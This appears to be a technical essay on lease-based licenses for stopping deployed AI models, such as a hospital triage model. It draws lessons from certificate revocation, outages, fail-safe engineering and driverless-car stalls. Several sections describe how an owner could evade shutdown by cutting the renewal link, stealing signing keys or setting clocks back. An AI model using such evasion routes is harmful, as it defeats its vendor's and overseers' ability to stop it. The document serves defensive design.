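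Few designers seem to have dealt with any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep their memory between tasks, found that only 72 of 435 works covered authority. It found almost no mechanisms for revoking permissions or letting them expire.

### Choosing the length of a lease

Gray and Cheriton chose the length of a lease based on server load. A ten-second lease cut file-checking traffic to about a tenth of its level without a lease, and longer leases brought little further benefit. They assumed that failures were too rare to affect average performance, but a lease used for shutdown has to be judged by what happens during failures.

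A simple model can weigh the harm from needless outages against the harm from overruns. It assumes the hospital's server renews its lease so often that almost the full term remains when the link fails.

Ordinary outages happen v times a year and last m hours on average. Their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so an outage is equally likely to end in the next hour however long it has already lasted. The share of outages that outlast a lease of L hours is exp(−L/m), and these continue for another m hours on average after the lease expires. If each hour without the model costs c, the average yearly cost is v × c × m × exp(−L/m).

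Hostile cuts happen a times a year. In each one, somebody breaks the link to keep a model running after the vendor has decided to stop it, and doesn't restore the link. The model overruns by L hours at a cost of h an hour, so the yearly cost is a × h × L. Adding the two costs gives:

Yearly cost = v c m exp(−L/m) + a h L

Making the lease an hour longer adds about ah to the cost of overruns and saves about vc × exp(−L/m) in lapses. The total is lowest when these are equal, which happens at:

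L = m ln(vc / (ah))

If ah is greater than vc, the formula gives a negative length. The model should then run only while it is connected.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the hospital has 12 outages a year that last two hours on average, and each hour without the model costs $10,000 in extra staff and delays. Suppose also that a hostile cut happens once a century, and each hour of overrun costs $1 million. Then vc is $120,000, ah is $10,000, and the best length is 2 × ln(12), or about five hours.

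| Lease | Yearly cost of lapses | Yearly cost of overruns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $146,000 | $10,000 | $156,000 |
| 5 hours | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| 24 hours | about $1 | $240,000 | $240,000 |

The frequency of hostile cuts is the hardest figure to estimate, because the hospital may never have had one. The best lease would be 4.6 hours longer if they happened once in a thousand years, but only 22 minutes in total if they happened once a decade.

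The harm from an overrun also depends on what the system is allowed to do. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives an agent shorter leases on riskier permissions. In its example, an agent can hold permission to read data for up to 60 minutes, but permission to change it for only 20. Similarly, the hospital's vendor could let the model keep highlighting suspicious areas on scans for a week without contact, but keep reordering the queue for only five hours.

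In the model, renewing a lease takes no effort, which is a reasonable assumption if software handles it. If a person has to approve each renewal, short leases can backfire. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who are asked too often get tired and grant broad approvals that the system remembers. Once someone has set a five-minute lease to renew automatically, nobody decides whether to extend it.

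### Outages with long tails

The lengths of real outages may not follow an exponential distribution. Many outages last minutes, while a few, such as those after a flood or a cut undersea cable, last days or weeks. The average length can be the same as in an exponential distribution, but the best lease length and the losses that result from it may be very different.

The rule for choosing the lease length L works for any distribution of outage lengths. The vendor should lengthen the lease until c times the number of outages a year that outlast it equals ah. With the hospital's figures, this happens when only one outage a year outlasts the lease.

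Suppose the share of outages longer than L hours is 1 / (1 + L)^1.5. The average is still two hours, but an outage of more than a day now happens about once a decade, compared with about once in 13,600 years under the exponential distribution.

The best lease is now 4.2 hours, slightly shorter than before, but the yearly cost has more than doubled to about $147,000. An outage that outlasts the lease now lasts another ten hours on average, up from two. Lengthening the lease enough to cover these outages would cost more in overruns than it saved. The hospital would do better to arrange a backup route for renewals.

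If hostile cuts are rarer, the long tail affects the best lease length as well. At one hostile cut per thousand years, the best lease is about 9.6 hours for exponential outages and 23 hours for long-tailed ones. A vendor should therefore look at the hospital's record of long outages, not just the average.

### Cutting the link to force a lapse

Anyone who can block the link can make the permission lapse, but a longer lease means the attacker must keep it blocked for longer, which gives the hospital more time to find the cause.

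The cost model can include these attacks. Suppose f attackers a year block the link and wait for the lease to expire. Each extra hour of lease then saves a further fc. With the hospital's figures and one such attack every two years, the best lease rises from 5 to 6.4 hours.

With one attack a year, each extra hour on the lease saves $10,000, the same amount it costs in overruns. Ordinary outages add a little more to the saving, so a longer lease is cheaper, up to the longest time attackers can keep the link blocked. The right length therefore depends partly on whether the vendor is more worried about people who want to stop the model or people who want to keep it running.

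A lapse does more damage if the system can't recover from it. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (2017) describes a network in which each device needs the previous heartbeat to obtain the next, so a device that misses one can never rejoin. This keeps out a device that somebody has taken offline to tamper with, but blocking a healthy device's link for a single period could also remove it permanently. The hospital's server should be able to request a new license, with a new nonce, as soon as the link returns.

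Very short leases can lapse even when no one is attacking. Deochake simulated a network that lost a tenth of its messages. When services accepted heartbeats up to 10 seconds old, they wrongly refused 1.11 percent of requests. Accepting heartbeats up to 30 seconds old reduced this to 0.15 percent, and sending each heartbeat by two routes reduced it to 0.01 percent.

### Simultaneous expiry

If the vendor's license server fails, no hospital can renew its lease. Suppose 300 hospitals have 24-hour leases that renew every hour. Each lease has between 23 and 24 hours left when the server fails, so if the vendor can't repair it within a day, all 300 models stop within the same hour. An attacker could stop all of them by disabling that one server for a day.

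The vendor could vary the length of the leases between, say, 18 and 24 hours. The models would then stop gradually over about seven hours, and nearby hospitals could cover for each other. Asking the hospitals to renew at different minutes of the hour doesn't help much, because their leases would still expire within an hour of each other.

A recovering license server may also face hundreds of requests at once. Chubby's main server can respond to overload by granting longer leases, so that programs renew less often. A vendor that did this would also lengthen the longest possible overrun, probably without anyone deciding to.

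Gray and Cheriton describe a more efficient way to renew leases on files that many workstations share. The server regularly broadcasts one renewal to all of them. When it needs to change a file, it leaves that file out of the broadcast and waits for the leases on it to expire. The vendor could likewise sign one renewal for each version of its model and send it to every hospital. To stop the faulty version, it would stop signing renewals for that version. A broadcast can't contain each hospital's nonce, so the renewal would need an end date, and the hospitals would need accurate clocks.

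If the license server loses its records, the vendor can't assume that any model has stopped until the longest lease the server might have granted has expired. Gray and Cheriton's file server follows the same rule after a crash.

### Grace periods and licenses signed in advance

Software companies often allow a grace period after a license expires. If the model keeps running as before during that period, the grace period lengthens the lease. A 24-hour lease with a three-day grace period allows an overrun of up to four days, and the vendor should use that figure when it calculates the cost.

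During Chubby's grace period, by contrast, a program whose lease has run out stops using its stored data and waits for contact to return, for 45 seconds by default. If contact returns in time, the program continues without restarting. The hospital's server could similarly stop reading scans but keep the model loaded in memory. This would save time when the link came back and wouldn't add to the overrun.

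Vendors can also sign licenses in advance for a planned disconnection. If the hospital is replacing its network equipment and expects to be offline for a week, the vendor could send it seven daily licenses beforehand. The longest overrun is then a week, even though each license lasts a day. Deochake suggests that a batch of advance heartbeats cover at most a few times the normal lifetime of one heartbeat.

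### Losing the signing key

Every renewal depends on the vendor's secret signing key. Anyone who steals it can sign licenses for the faulty model forever, and the hospital's server will accept them. Deochake acknowledges that the heartbeat design can't deal with a stolen parent key offline, because each service must receive a message to stop trusting the matching public key. The design therefore keeps the signing key inside protected hardware.

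The vendor could limit the damage by making the signing key expire unless renewed. The hospital's server would trust the key for 30 days at a time, and the vendor would renew that trust with a second key, which it keeps in a safe and rarely uses. A thief with only the signing key could then keep the model running for at most 30 days plus the length of one license.

If a fire destroys the only copy of the key, the vendor can't renew any leases, and every hospital's model stops when its lease runs out. The vendor can prepare for this by installing the public half of a spare key on each server.

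The vendor could also divide the power to sign among several people or organizations. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a quorum of states could control the rules on AI chips. If any three of five key holders can sign a license, a thief needs to steal three keys, and the vendor can still issue licenses after losing two. But any three holders can stop the model in every hospital by refusing to sign.

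## What revoked certificates and software licenses show

Websites have secret keys too, and thieves sometimes steal them. News of the theft then has to reach browsers over unreliable connections, so the web has become the largest long-running test of revocation, which means withdrawing a permission before it expires.

When someone opens a bank's website, the site sends the browser a certificate, a file that links a public key to that web address. An organization called a certificate authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the address. The browser checks the signature and the dates, and may also check whether the authority has revoked the certificate. A thief who has copied the bank's secret key can impersonate the bank until the certificate expires or browsers learn of the revocation.

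### How a browser learns of a revocation

The oldest method is a revocation list:

1. The bank tells its certificate authority that somebody has stolen the key.
2. The authority adds the certificate's serial number to a list, signs the list and publishes it.
3. The browser downloads the list from an address given in the certificate and looks for the number.

Each list has its own end date, so browsers have to keep downloading new ones, some of them large. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) found that the typical certificate pointed to a list of 51 kilobytes and that one of Apple's lists had reached 76 megabytes.

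The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a browser check the status of a single certificate. The browser sends the serial number to the certificate authority, which returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", usually valid for a few days. The answer is small, but the browser has to wait for it, and the authority learns which sites each person visits. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) put the median wait at about 300 milliseconds.

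With stapling, the bank's server regularly requests its certificate's status from the authority and sends the signed response to each visitor with the certificate, so the browser doesn't have to contact the authority. However, a thief with the bank's key can leave the response out, or save a "good" one from before the revocation and keep sending it until it expires.

A marker in the certificate, called Must-Staple, closes the first of these gaps by telling the browser to expect a current answer. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), by the Chrome engineer Adam Langley, points out that this has the same effect as a certificate that lasts only a few days. Must-Staple turns the revocation check into a lease, because the website has to keep obtaining new approvals.

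### Soft-fail and hard-fail

A browser that gets no response to a revocation check can't distinguish a failure of the authority's server from an attacker blocking the request. It can either reject the certificate (hard-fail) or accept it (soft-fail).

Langley explained that browsers chose soft-fail partly because status servers are sometimes unreachable for innocent reasons. Hotel Wi-Fi, for example, often has a secure login page but blocks all other traffic until the guest logs in, so a browser that hard-failed could never get past that page. Hard-fail would also let an attacker take down many websites at once by flooding one authority's status server.

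*OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* (Aas, 2025) reports that Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free certificates, handled about 340 billion certificate status requests a month at its peak in 2025. If even one request in a thousand had gone unanswered, hard-fail, which blocks a connection when the status check gets no answer, could have blocked up to 340 million connections a month.

Browser makers also compete with each other, and Liu and colleagues note that a browser that rejects a page looks broken to users if a less careful browser would load it. AI vendors could face the same pressure if their models stopped during network outages and a competitor's models kept running.

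Soft-fail checks usually fail when they are needed, and Langley compared them to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". To use a stolen key, a thief must intercept the victim's traffic, perhaps by running a fake Wi-Fi hotspot. Anyone who can do that can usually also block the status request, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

Liu and colleagues prefer hard-fail, arguing that it would make users aware of the risk and push authorities to run more reliable servers. They also think flooding is manageable, because an authority can copy its lists and signed answers to many servers in advance, though this would not help the hotel guest, who cannot reach any of those servers.

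Google stopped Chrome from making most online checks and instead used Chrome's update system to send every browser a short list of important revocations. An attacker only has to block an online check during the attack, but has to block the list continuously from the moment of revocation. Someone running a fake hotspot in a café can rarely do that, but the owner of an AI server can do it by keeping the server offline.

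### How well revocation worked

Liu and colleagues found about 5.1 million valid website certificates in 74 scans of the internet made between October 2013 and March 2015. They also downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day for six months. By the end, authorities had revoked more than 8 percent of the certificates that had not yet expired.

A set of 244 tests checked whether browsers detected revocations. Some tests used revoked certificates, and others used unreachable status servers. The tests ran on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. No browser passed every test in its default settings. Internet Explorer made the most checks, while browsers on phones made none. The two Android browsers tested requested stapled responses but ignored them, even when the response was "revoked".

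Chrome's list contained 41,105 of about 11.5 million revocations, or roughly one in 280. Google designed the list for emergencies, and most revocations are routine, so this figure makes the list look worse than it was. But among the 1,000 most popular web domains, the list included only 41 of 392 revoked certificates.

Certificate owners acted slowly during the mass revocations of 2014. Heartbleed was a bug in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, possibly including its secret key, without leaving a trace. After the bug became public on 7 April, every affected site needed to repair its software, get a certificate with a new key and revoke the old one. Netcraft counted more than 80,000 revocations in the first eight days.

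Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, studied 628,692 certificates from the million most popular domains. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, owners had not replaced 73 percent of the vulnerable certificates and had not revoked 87 percent. When owners did get a new certificate, they left the old one valid 60 percent of the time. Revocations fell sharply at weekends.

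The main cause of the delay was that most owners hadn't asked for a revocation. The authorities themselves had updated more than 95 percent of their lists within the previous day. The old certificates would eventually have expired without a request from their owners or a message to browsers.

But expiry does not help if renewal is careless. Zhang and colleagues point out that issuing a new certificate for the same stolen key lets the thief keep using the copy. Similarly, a license server that automatically renews the license for the hospital's faulty model will keep the model running until someone at the vendor turns renewal off.

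### The move to shorter lifetimes

The CA/Browser Forum, in which certificate authorities and browser makers agree on rules for certificates, has gradually come to rely less on revocation and more on expiry. Its 2023 proposal, *SC-63*, made OCSP, a protocol for checking a certificate's status online, optional. It also removed the requirement to revoke certificates that last only a few days, since they would soon expire anyway. For other certificates, authorities must publish revocation lists and issue a new list within 24 hours of recording a revocation (CA/Browser Forum, 2023).

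In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47, in three steps. Twenty-five certificate authorities voted for the change and five abstained. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla supported it. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that revocation works only if several parties act, whereas browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. It adds that the information in a certificate becomes less trustworthy with age, for example when a web address changes hands.

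*SC081v3 and the 47‑Day Certificate Era* (2025) gives the dates of the three steps, and *47-Day TLS Certificates* confirms that the first took effect on schedule. Let's Encrypt is moving ahead of the later limits:

| From | Industry maximum | Let's Encrypt default |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
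| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

In December 2026, the maximum certificate lifetime is 200 days, and Let's Encrypt still issues 90-day certificates by default. Let's Encrypt had already ended support for Must-Staple when it turned off its OCSP service on 6 August 2025, mainly to protect people's privacy. It now publishes revocations only as lists.

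Since January 2026, any Let's Encrypt customer has been able to choose a certificate that lasts 160 hours, just under a week. *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* (McPherrin, 2026) presents these certificates as a way to rely less on revocation, which it says "is an unreliable system". Let's Encrypt has no plan to make them the default, because many customers have not fully automated their renewals. The vast majority of its certificates still lasted 90 days in July 2026, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*.

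Most owners of these websites therefore still accept the risk that a thief could use a stolen key for up to three months. Let's Encrypt chose a 90-day limit in 2015 partly because people could still renew certificates by hand at that interval. A much shorter limit would have protected users better against stolen keys, but it would have broken more websites whose owners forgot to renew.

### When renewal fails

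Automatic renewal can fail as well. Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) warns customers to check their renewal scripts for fixed numbers such as 83, 80 or 60. A script that renews a certificate after 80 days has ten days to spare if the certificate lasts 90 days, but it would renew a 64-day certificate 16 days after it expires.

*Let's Encrypt certificates drop to 64 days in February* (Heaton, 2026) describes how the website DevOps Daily tested common renewal programs with real 64-day certificates from Let's Encrypt's test service. Current versions got their renewal time from Let's Encrypt and renewed around day 42, leaving three weeks to fix any problem. Some older setups of the program acme.sh would have renewed the certificate after it had expired.

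The hospital's vendor could likewise put the next renewal time in each license, so it could later shorten the lease without anyone editing a script at the hospital. The server would have to check that the renewal time came before the license expired.

An expired certificate can also block a license renewal. The hospital's server may need its own certificate to open a secure connection to the vendor. If that certificate expires during an outage, the vendor's license server could reject the connection after the link returns, and the model would stay off even though the vendor was willing to let it run. The vendor needs either a certificate that outlasts any likely outage or another way to identify the server.

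### The Ericsson outage

On 6 December 2018, an expired certificate shut down mobile data for millions of people. Ericsson had built the certificate into software it makes for mobile networks, which use it to keep track of customers' phones as they move around. When the certificate expired at 4:30 am, the software failed.

*O2 network outage* (2019), by the British telecoms regulator Ofcom, reports that the disruption lasted almost 23 hours and affected all 25 million direct customers of the operator O2. Engineers needed about 12 hours to find a fix. They then restored service gradually to avoid overloading the network. 2G and 3G were back by 9:30 pm, and 4G by 3:12 the next morning.

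The fault also affected SoftBank's users in Japan and some British health service organizations, according to Computing's *Ericsson apologises for O2 network outage* (2018). Tech Monitor (2018) reported that it affected an estimated 11 countries.

Nobody had decided to stop the software. O2 didn't know about the built-in certificate, and its tests of new software were not designed to find one. Ofcom concluded that O2 had not broken its obligations, but told operators to ask suppliers how they manage certificates, especially those built into software.

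A hospital could avoid a similar surprise by asking its vendor for every expiry date in the system, then running a spare copy of the software with the clock set forward. It should also check what its backup link depends on. If the hospital relied on a mobile network to renew a five-hour lease, an outage like O2's could stop the model even if the hospital's own equipment and the vendor's license server were working.

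### Commercial licenses for isolated sites

Software companies have long sold expiring licenses to customers whose machines have no internet connection. Some supply a server that the customer runs on site to issue temporary licenses to other machines. NVIDIA has offered such a server for software that divides its graphics chips among several virtual machines. Other companies provide a license file with an end date. Microsoft, for example, has offered some of its AI services in containers, which are packages holding a program and everything it needs to run. These can work offline after the customer downloads a license file.

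A short lease would not promptly stop a disconnected model if the license server were inside the hospital. Suppose the model needs a new license from that server every hour. If the outside link fails, the model can still reach the server and renew its license. How long it can run after the vendor decides to stop it then depends on how long the vendor has authorized the server to keep granting licenses. If the vendor has authorized the server for a year, the model could run for most of a year after that decision.

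Certificate authorities delegate their power in a similar way. Most keep their main signing key in reserve and use it to sign intermediate certificates, whose keys then sign certificates for websites. Liu and colleagues found 1,946 intermediate certificates, 18 of which gave no address where a browser could check for revocation. Anyone who stole the key to one of those 18 could have issued certificates for any website, and browsers could not have learned through the usual checks that the intermediate certificate had been revoked.

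A one-year license file also allows an overrun of up to a year. Such terms make sense when a license is meant to collect payment, because a few extra weeks of use lose the vendor some fees, while a lapse could shut down a paying customer's business. When overruns do little harm and lapses do a lot, the cost model for choosing a lease leads to long leases, and generous grace periods also become attractive. A vendor that used its billing licenses to stop dangerous models would have to choose new terms, because an overrun could do far more harm.

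### Who enforces the end date

When a bank's website certificate expires, the bank's server can keep running and sending the certificate, but visitors' browsers will reject it or warn the visitor. The bank can't prevent this because the browsers belong to other people, who want protection from thieves impersonating banks.

The hospital's model is different because the same owner controls both the model and the machine that checks its license. A hospital that sets its server's clock back gets to keep using its model, whereas a person who sets a computer's clock back so that the browser accepts an expired certificate mainly puts themselves at risk. End dates work reliably on the web, but that is weak evidence that they would work against an owner who wants to evade them.

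The web is a better guide to AI agents that need services from other companies, such as an agent that orders a hospital's supplies. Like a browser, the supplier checks the end date against a clock that the hospital can't change. A model that only reads scans on the hospital's own servers doesn't need any other company to cooperate.

In the Ericsson outage, by contrast, the check was part of the software it stopped, and experienced engineers took half a day to get around it. But they had not expected the problem and first had to find its cause. An owner who planned to evade a license check could study the software for months beforehand, although probably without the vendor's help.

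Soft-fail looks even worse when the owner is the opponent, since the owner can block the check at any time. It can still help against other people. Langley made an exception for signatures on programs because an attacker may be able to email someone a malicious program but not interfere with that person's internet connection. Similarly, if an intruder tricks hospital staff into installing a version of the model that the vendor has revoked, an online check can catch that version before it runs as long as the link is working, even if the server would have accepted it had the check gone unanswered.

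## What the system should do when permission lapses

A lease determines when the hospital's model loses its permission, but not what the server should do next. The server could switch the model off, hand the queue to a simpler program, or let the model carry on with less important work. Engineers who build brakes, aircraft and chemical plants have faced similar choices for decades.

### Four ways to fail

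Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, found that many publications on automated driving used terms such as "fail-safe" without defining them. They proposed definitions that depend on how a system behaves once it has a fault:

| Term | Free of unreasonable risk? | Still does its job? |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Yes | Yes, at least as well as normal |
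| Fail-degraded | Yes | Yes, but less well than normal |
| Fail-safe | Yes | No |
| Fail-unsafe | No | Perhaps |

Some engineers use "fail-operational" for the first two rows together.

Fail-secure differs from fail-safe because it concerns intruders. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *fail safe* as a shutdown that prevents damage to data, property and life but might still compromise security. SynAc's online glossary, *Terms*, defines fail-secure as a shutdown that preserves security but might still cause damage.

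Electric door locks can be fail-safe or fail-secure. A fail-safe lock unlocks when the power fails, so people can escape a fire, but a thief can also walk in. A fail-secure lock stays locked, though it usually has an inside handle that lets people out.

Railway brakes are fail-safe. Air pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes off, so if a hose splits or a carriage breaks away, the pressure drops and the brakes come on. An aircraft can't stop in midair, so airliners with electronic flight controls carry several computers, and if one fails, the others take over. After several failures, many airliners switch to a simpler control mode with fewer automatic protections, which makes them fail-degraded.

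If the hospital's server halts the model when the license ends, the server is fail-secure against anyone who wants to keep a withdrawn model running. Whether it is also fail-safe depends on how the shutdown affects patients.

Stolte and colleagues apply labels such as "fail-operational" and "fail-unsafe" to a particular combination of faults, because a system can handle one combination well and another badly. When the hospital's link is down, a server that keeps the model running is fail-operational if the model is sound and fail-unsafe if it is faulty, but the server can't detect whether the model is faulty.

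### When no safe state is within reach

Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. They cite the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, who pointed out that a safe state is a condition of the thing under control, not of the computer that controls it. When the hospital's server is off, the patients are therefore safe only if somebody else is sorting the scans.

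Some tasks have no safe state that a system can reach at once. A car on a motorway has to keep driving until it finds somewhere to pull over. According to *Electrical power systems*, guidance from the British safety regulator HSE, large chemical plants should go to a safe state when they lose power, but some need power to stay safe. Instrumentation Tools' *Trips and Interlocks* distinguishes passive protection, such as cutting the power, from active protection, such as emergency cooling. A nuclear reactor needs both, because control rods stop the chain reaction within seconds but the fuel keeps producing heat and has to be cooled long afterward.

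A safe state may also be temporary. In 2013 a crew member parked an oil train on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec. After firefighters shut down its locomotive to put out a fire, the air brakes slowly lost pressure, and the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train. It rolled into the town and killed 47 people. Sorting scans by hand could likewise be safe for one night but not for a week, because the extra radiologists would be exhausted by then.

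### De-energize-to-trip

Many industrial plants have a separate system for emergency shutdowns, which engineers call trips. They often design these systems to IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment. Risknowlogy's *Energize-to-Trip vs De-energize-to-Trip in Functional Safety* describes one of their first decisions, which is whether a trip should need power.

In a de-energize-to-trip system, losing power causes the trip. For example, an electric current might hold a valve open against a spring. If the current stops, the spring closes the valve, whether because of a power cut, a broken cable or a deliberate command. An energize-to-trip system needs power and a working cable during the emergency in order to trip.

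A stop order works only if a signal arrives, as in an energize-to-trip design. Under a lease, the AI system stops when its license lapses, just as a de-energize-to-trip design shuts equipment down when the current is lost.

Foord and Howard's *Energise to trip?* presents the choice as one between safety and availability. De-energize-to-trip systems cause more needless shutdowns, which can be dangerous. Some fire-suppression systems fill a room with gas that could suffocate anyone inside, so engineers often design them to release it only on a positive signal. The engineers then have to monitor the cable and provide backup power. But HSENI's *HSE Safety Alert* warns that faults in industrial backup supplies have cut power to emergency shutdown systems.

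### Drones that lose their control link

Drone pilots lose radio contact often enough that autopilots come with a planned response. Many consumer drones let the pilot choose in advance whether the drone should hover, land or return to its takeoff point. ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot, can also continue a preloaded mission. Large military drones often follow a preset route to a place where they can circle while the crew tries to restore contact. They can also transmit a code so that air traffic controllers know the link is lost.

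The best response depends on the situation. Hovering drains the battery, landing might put the drone in a lake, and a drone that flies home too low could hit a building. Continuing the mission makes sense for a survey of empty farmland, but not if the pilot lost contact just before they could order the drone away from a rescue helicopter.

The planned response can also fail. In August 2010 the US Navy lost its link to a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, during a test flight in Maryland. The helicopter was supposed to return to base, but a software fault prevented this. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control from another ground station.

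An attacker may want to trigger a drone's lost-link response. After Iran captured an American RQ-170 drone in 2011, an Iranian engineer claimed that a team had jammed its link and then sent it false satellite positions, so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base. US officials blamed a malfunction, and the claim remains unproven. But a drone that flies home by satellite navigation is vulnerable to this kind of trick, and an attacker would start by jamming its link.

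### Waymo's stalled cars

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The driverless taxi company Waymo told the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm (Waymo, 2026).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed and waits for the answer. The remote workers give advice but do not drive the cars. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day.

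The system kept up with requests for about five hours. Around 5 pm the number of requests rose far above normal, answers slowed, and some cars sat at intersections and added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. If remote workers could answer 20 requests a minute and 25 arrived, 150 would be waiting after half an hour, and the next car would wait seven and a half minutes. Waiting cars also get in the way of others. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noted in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other.

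Waymo counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in its filing. Over 96 percent ended when the car drove on by itself, and in the rest somebody had to retrieve it. Waymo cautions that ordinary traffic and other causes account for some of the stops. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that at least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

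Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that the mayor texted Waymo's chief executive about a car blocking a fire truck at 5:46 pm, nine minutes before Waymo suspended service. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the episode was an "operational management failure" and that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars began having trouble.

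The outage may have been partly a network failure. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. A Waymo spokesperson told Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell (*WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, 2025) that poor local connectivity had delayed confirmations. Waymo's later filing mentions only the surge in requests. Whether the cause is poor connectivity or too many requests, a car waiting at an intersection receives no answer.

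The driverless truck company Aurora (2026) told a US senator that if a request goes unanswered for any reason, the truck should make a safe maneuver, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo replied in the same set of letters that its cars can keep driving to a suitable place to pull over if they lose contact with remote assistance. In December, however, some cars waited at intersections, perhaps because their links still worked but the answers were late. A time limit on each request would cover both lost links and late answers. For example, after 30 seconds without an answer, a car could do what it would do if its link had failed.

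These stops also exposed a weakness in SAE J3016, the industry's scale of driving automation. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it. At level 4, a car that can't finish its trip must reach a "minimal risk condition" by itself. Stolte and colleagues found that standards differ on whether this condition counts as a safe state, and concluded that it is not necessarily safe. Smith, who has campaigned for a minimum standard, says a system that simply pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3.

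Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars in it make fewer requests. At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo director said the company could now tell the whole fleet about a regional outage, so that cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance," as Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. This would probably have helped in December, but the message travels over the network, so it can't reach a car that has already lost its connection. Such a car would have to infer the outage itself, perhaps from several dark signals in a row.

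Another approach is to withdraw cars before trouble starts. Waymo paused its San Francisco service again on 18 November 2026 after cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before the pause, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At least one car still blocked traffic, but with a smaller fleet, fewer cars can get stranded.

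A stop that is safe for one car can be dangerous when many cars make it at once. On 31 March 2026, more than a hundred of Baidu's robotaxis stopped at the same time in Wuhan, China, some on overpasses, and trapped passengers for up to two hours, according to Gioino (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that a suspected system failure had triggered safety stops. Customer service staff blamed network abnormalities, according to EVMagz, but Baidu had not confirmed the cause at the time.

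### Withdrawing a model in steps

A system can give up its functions gradually. NIST's *fail soft* defines this approach as ending selected non-essential functions when a failure occurs. An AI system whose license is running out could go through five steps:

1. **Full service.** The model works normally.
2. **No new tasks.** It finishes what it has started.
3. **No outside actions.** It can show its output to people, but it can't send messages, change records or operate equipment.
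4. **Fallback.** A simpler program without AI, or staff following a written procedure, does the essential part of the job.
5. **Off.** The server removes the model from memory.

The table applies these steps to the hospital's system and two others. One is a chat assistant that runs on a company's own server and answers questions, sends emails and books travel. The other is an AI controller for a power grid, which adjusts the output of power stations and operates switches. All times are illustrative and measured from the last license renewal.

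| Step | Chat assistant | Hospital model | Grid controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full service | Until hour 24 | Until hour 5 | Until minute 10 |
| No new tasks | Until hour 25: finishes open requests | For 5 more minutes: finishes ranking scans it has begun | Until minute 15: finishes switching operations it has begun |
| No outside actions | Until hour 26: writes drafts but sends nothing | Until day 7: highlights areas on scans but cannot reorder the queue | Until 2 hours 15 minutes: shows suggestions to human operators |
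| Fallback | From hour 24: a search page and a help-desk number | From hour 5: sorts new scans by the referring doctor's urgency rating, then by waiting time | From minute 10: ordinary software sets output; from minute 15, operators also control the switches |
| Off | Hour 26 | Day 7 | 2 hours 15 minutes |

The fallback has to start as soon as the model stops taking new work, because scans keep arriving and demand for electricity keeps changing. It continues after the model is off.

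The chat assistant is the easiest to stop, because its users can write their own emails for a day. The company could skip the middle steps if they were too much trouble to build, since those steps mainly prevent half-finished work, such as a trip with a flight booked but no hotel.

Strictly speaking, highlighting new scans at the hospital is a new task, but the vendor has given it a longer lease because a doctor still reads every scan. Highlighting can still do harm, because the faulty version misses some life-threatening bleeds and a doctor who sees no highlight may look less carefully. If ranking does $1 million of harm an hour, as in the earlier example, it does $5 million of harm in five hours. If highlighting does only $5,000 of harm an hour, the remaining 163 hours of the week add $815,000. The vendor should add up the harm over all the steps, and might decide that a week is too long.

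The grid controller gets the least time because it could do serious damage within minutes. Even ten minutes is too long to rely on a lease alone, so the grid also needs automatic equipment that disconnects overloaded lines whatever the AI orders.

Freezing the grid controller would be dangerous too. If demand rises by 100 megawatts every five minutes while the controller's last orders stay in force, the grid is 300 megawatts short after 15 minutes. Speed regulators at power stations make up some of the difference, but not indefinitely. A half-finished switching operation can also leave a line overloaded, which is why the controller gets five minutes to finish.

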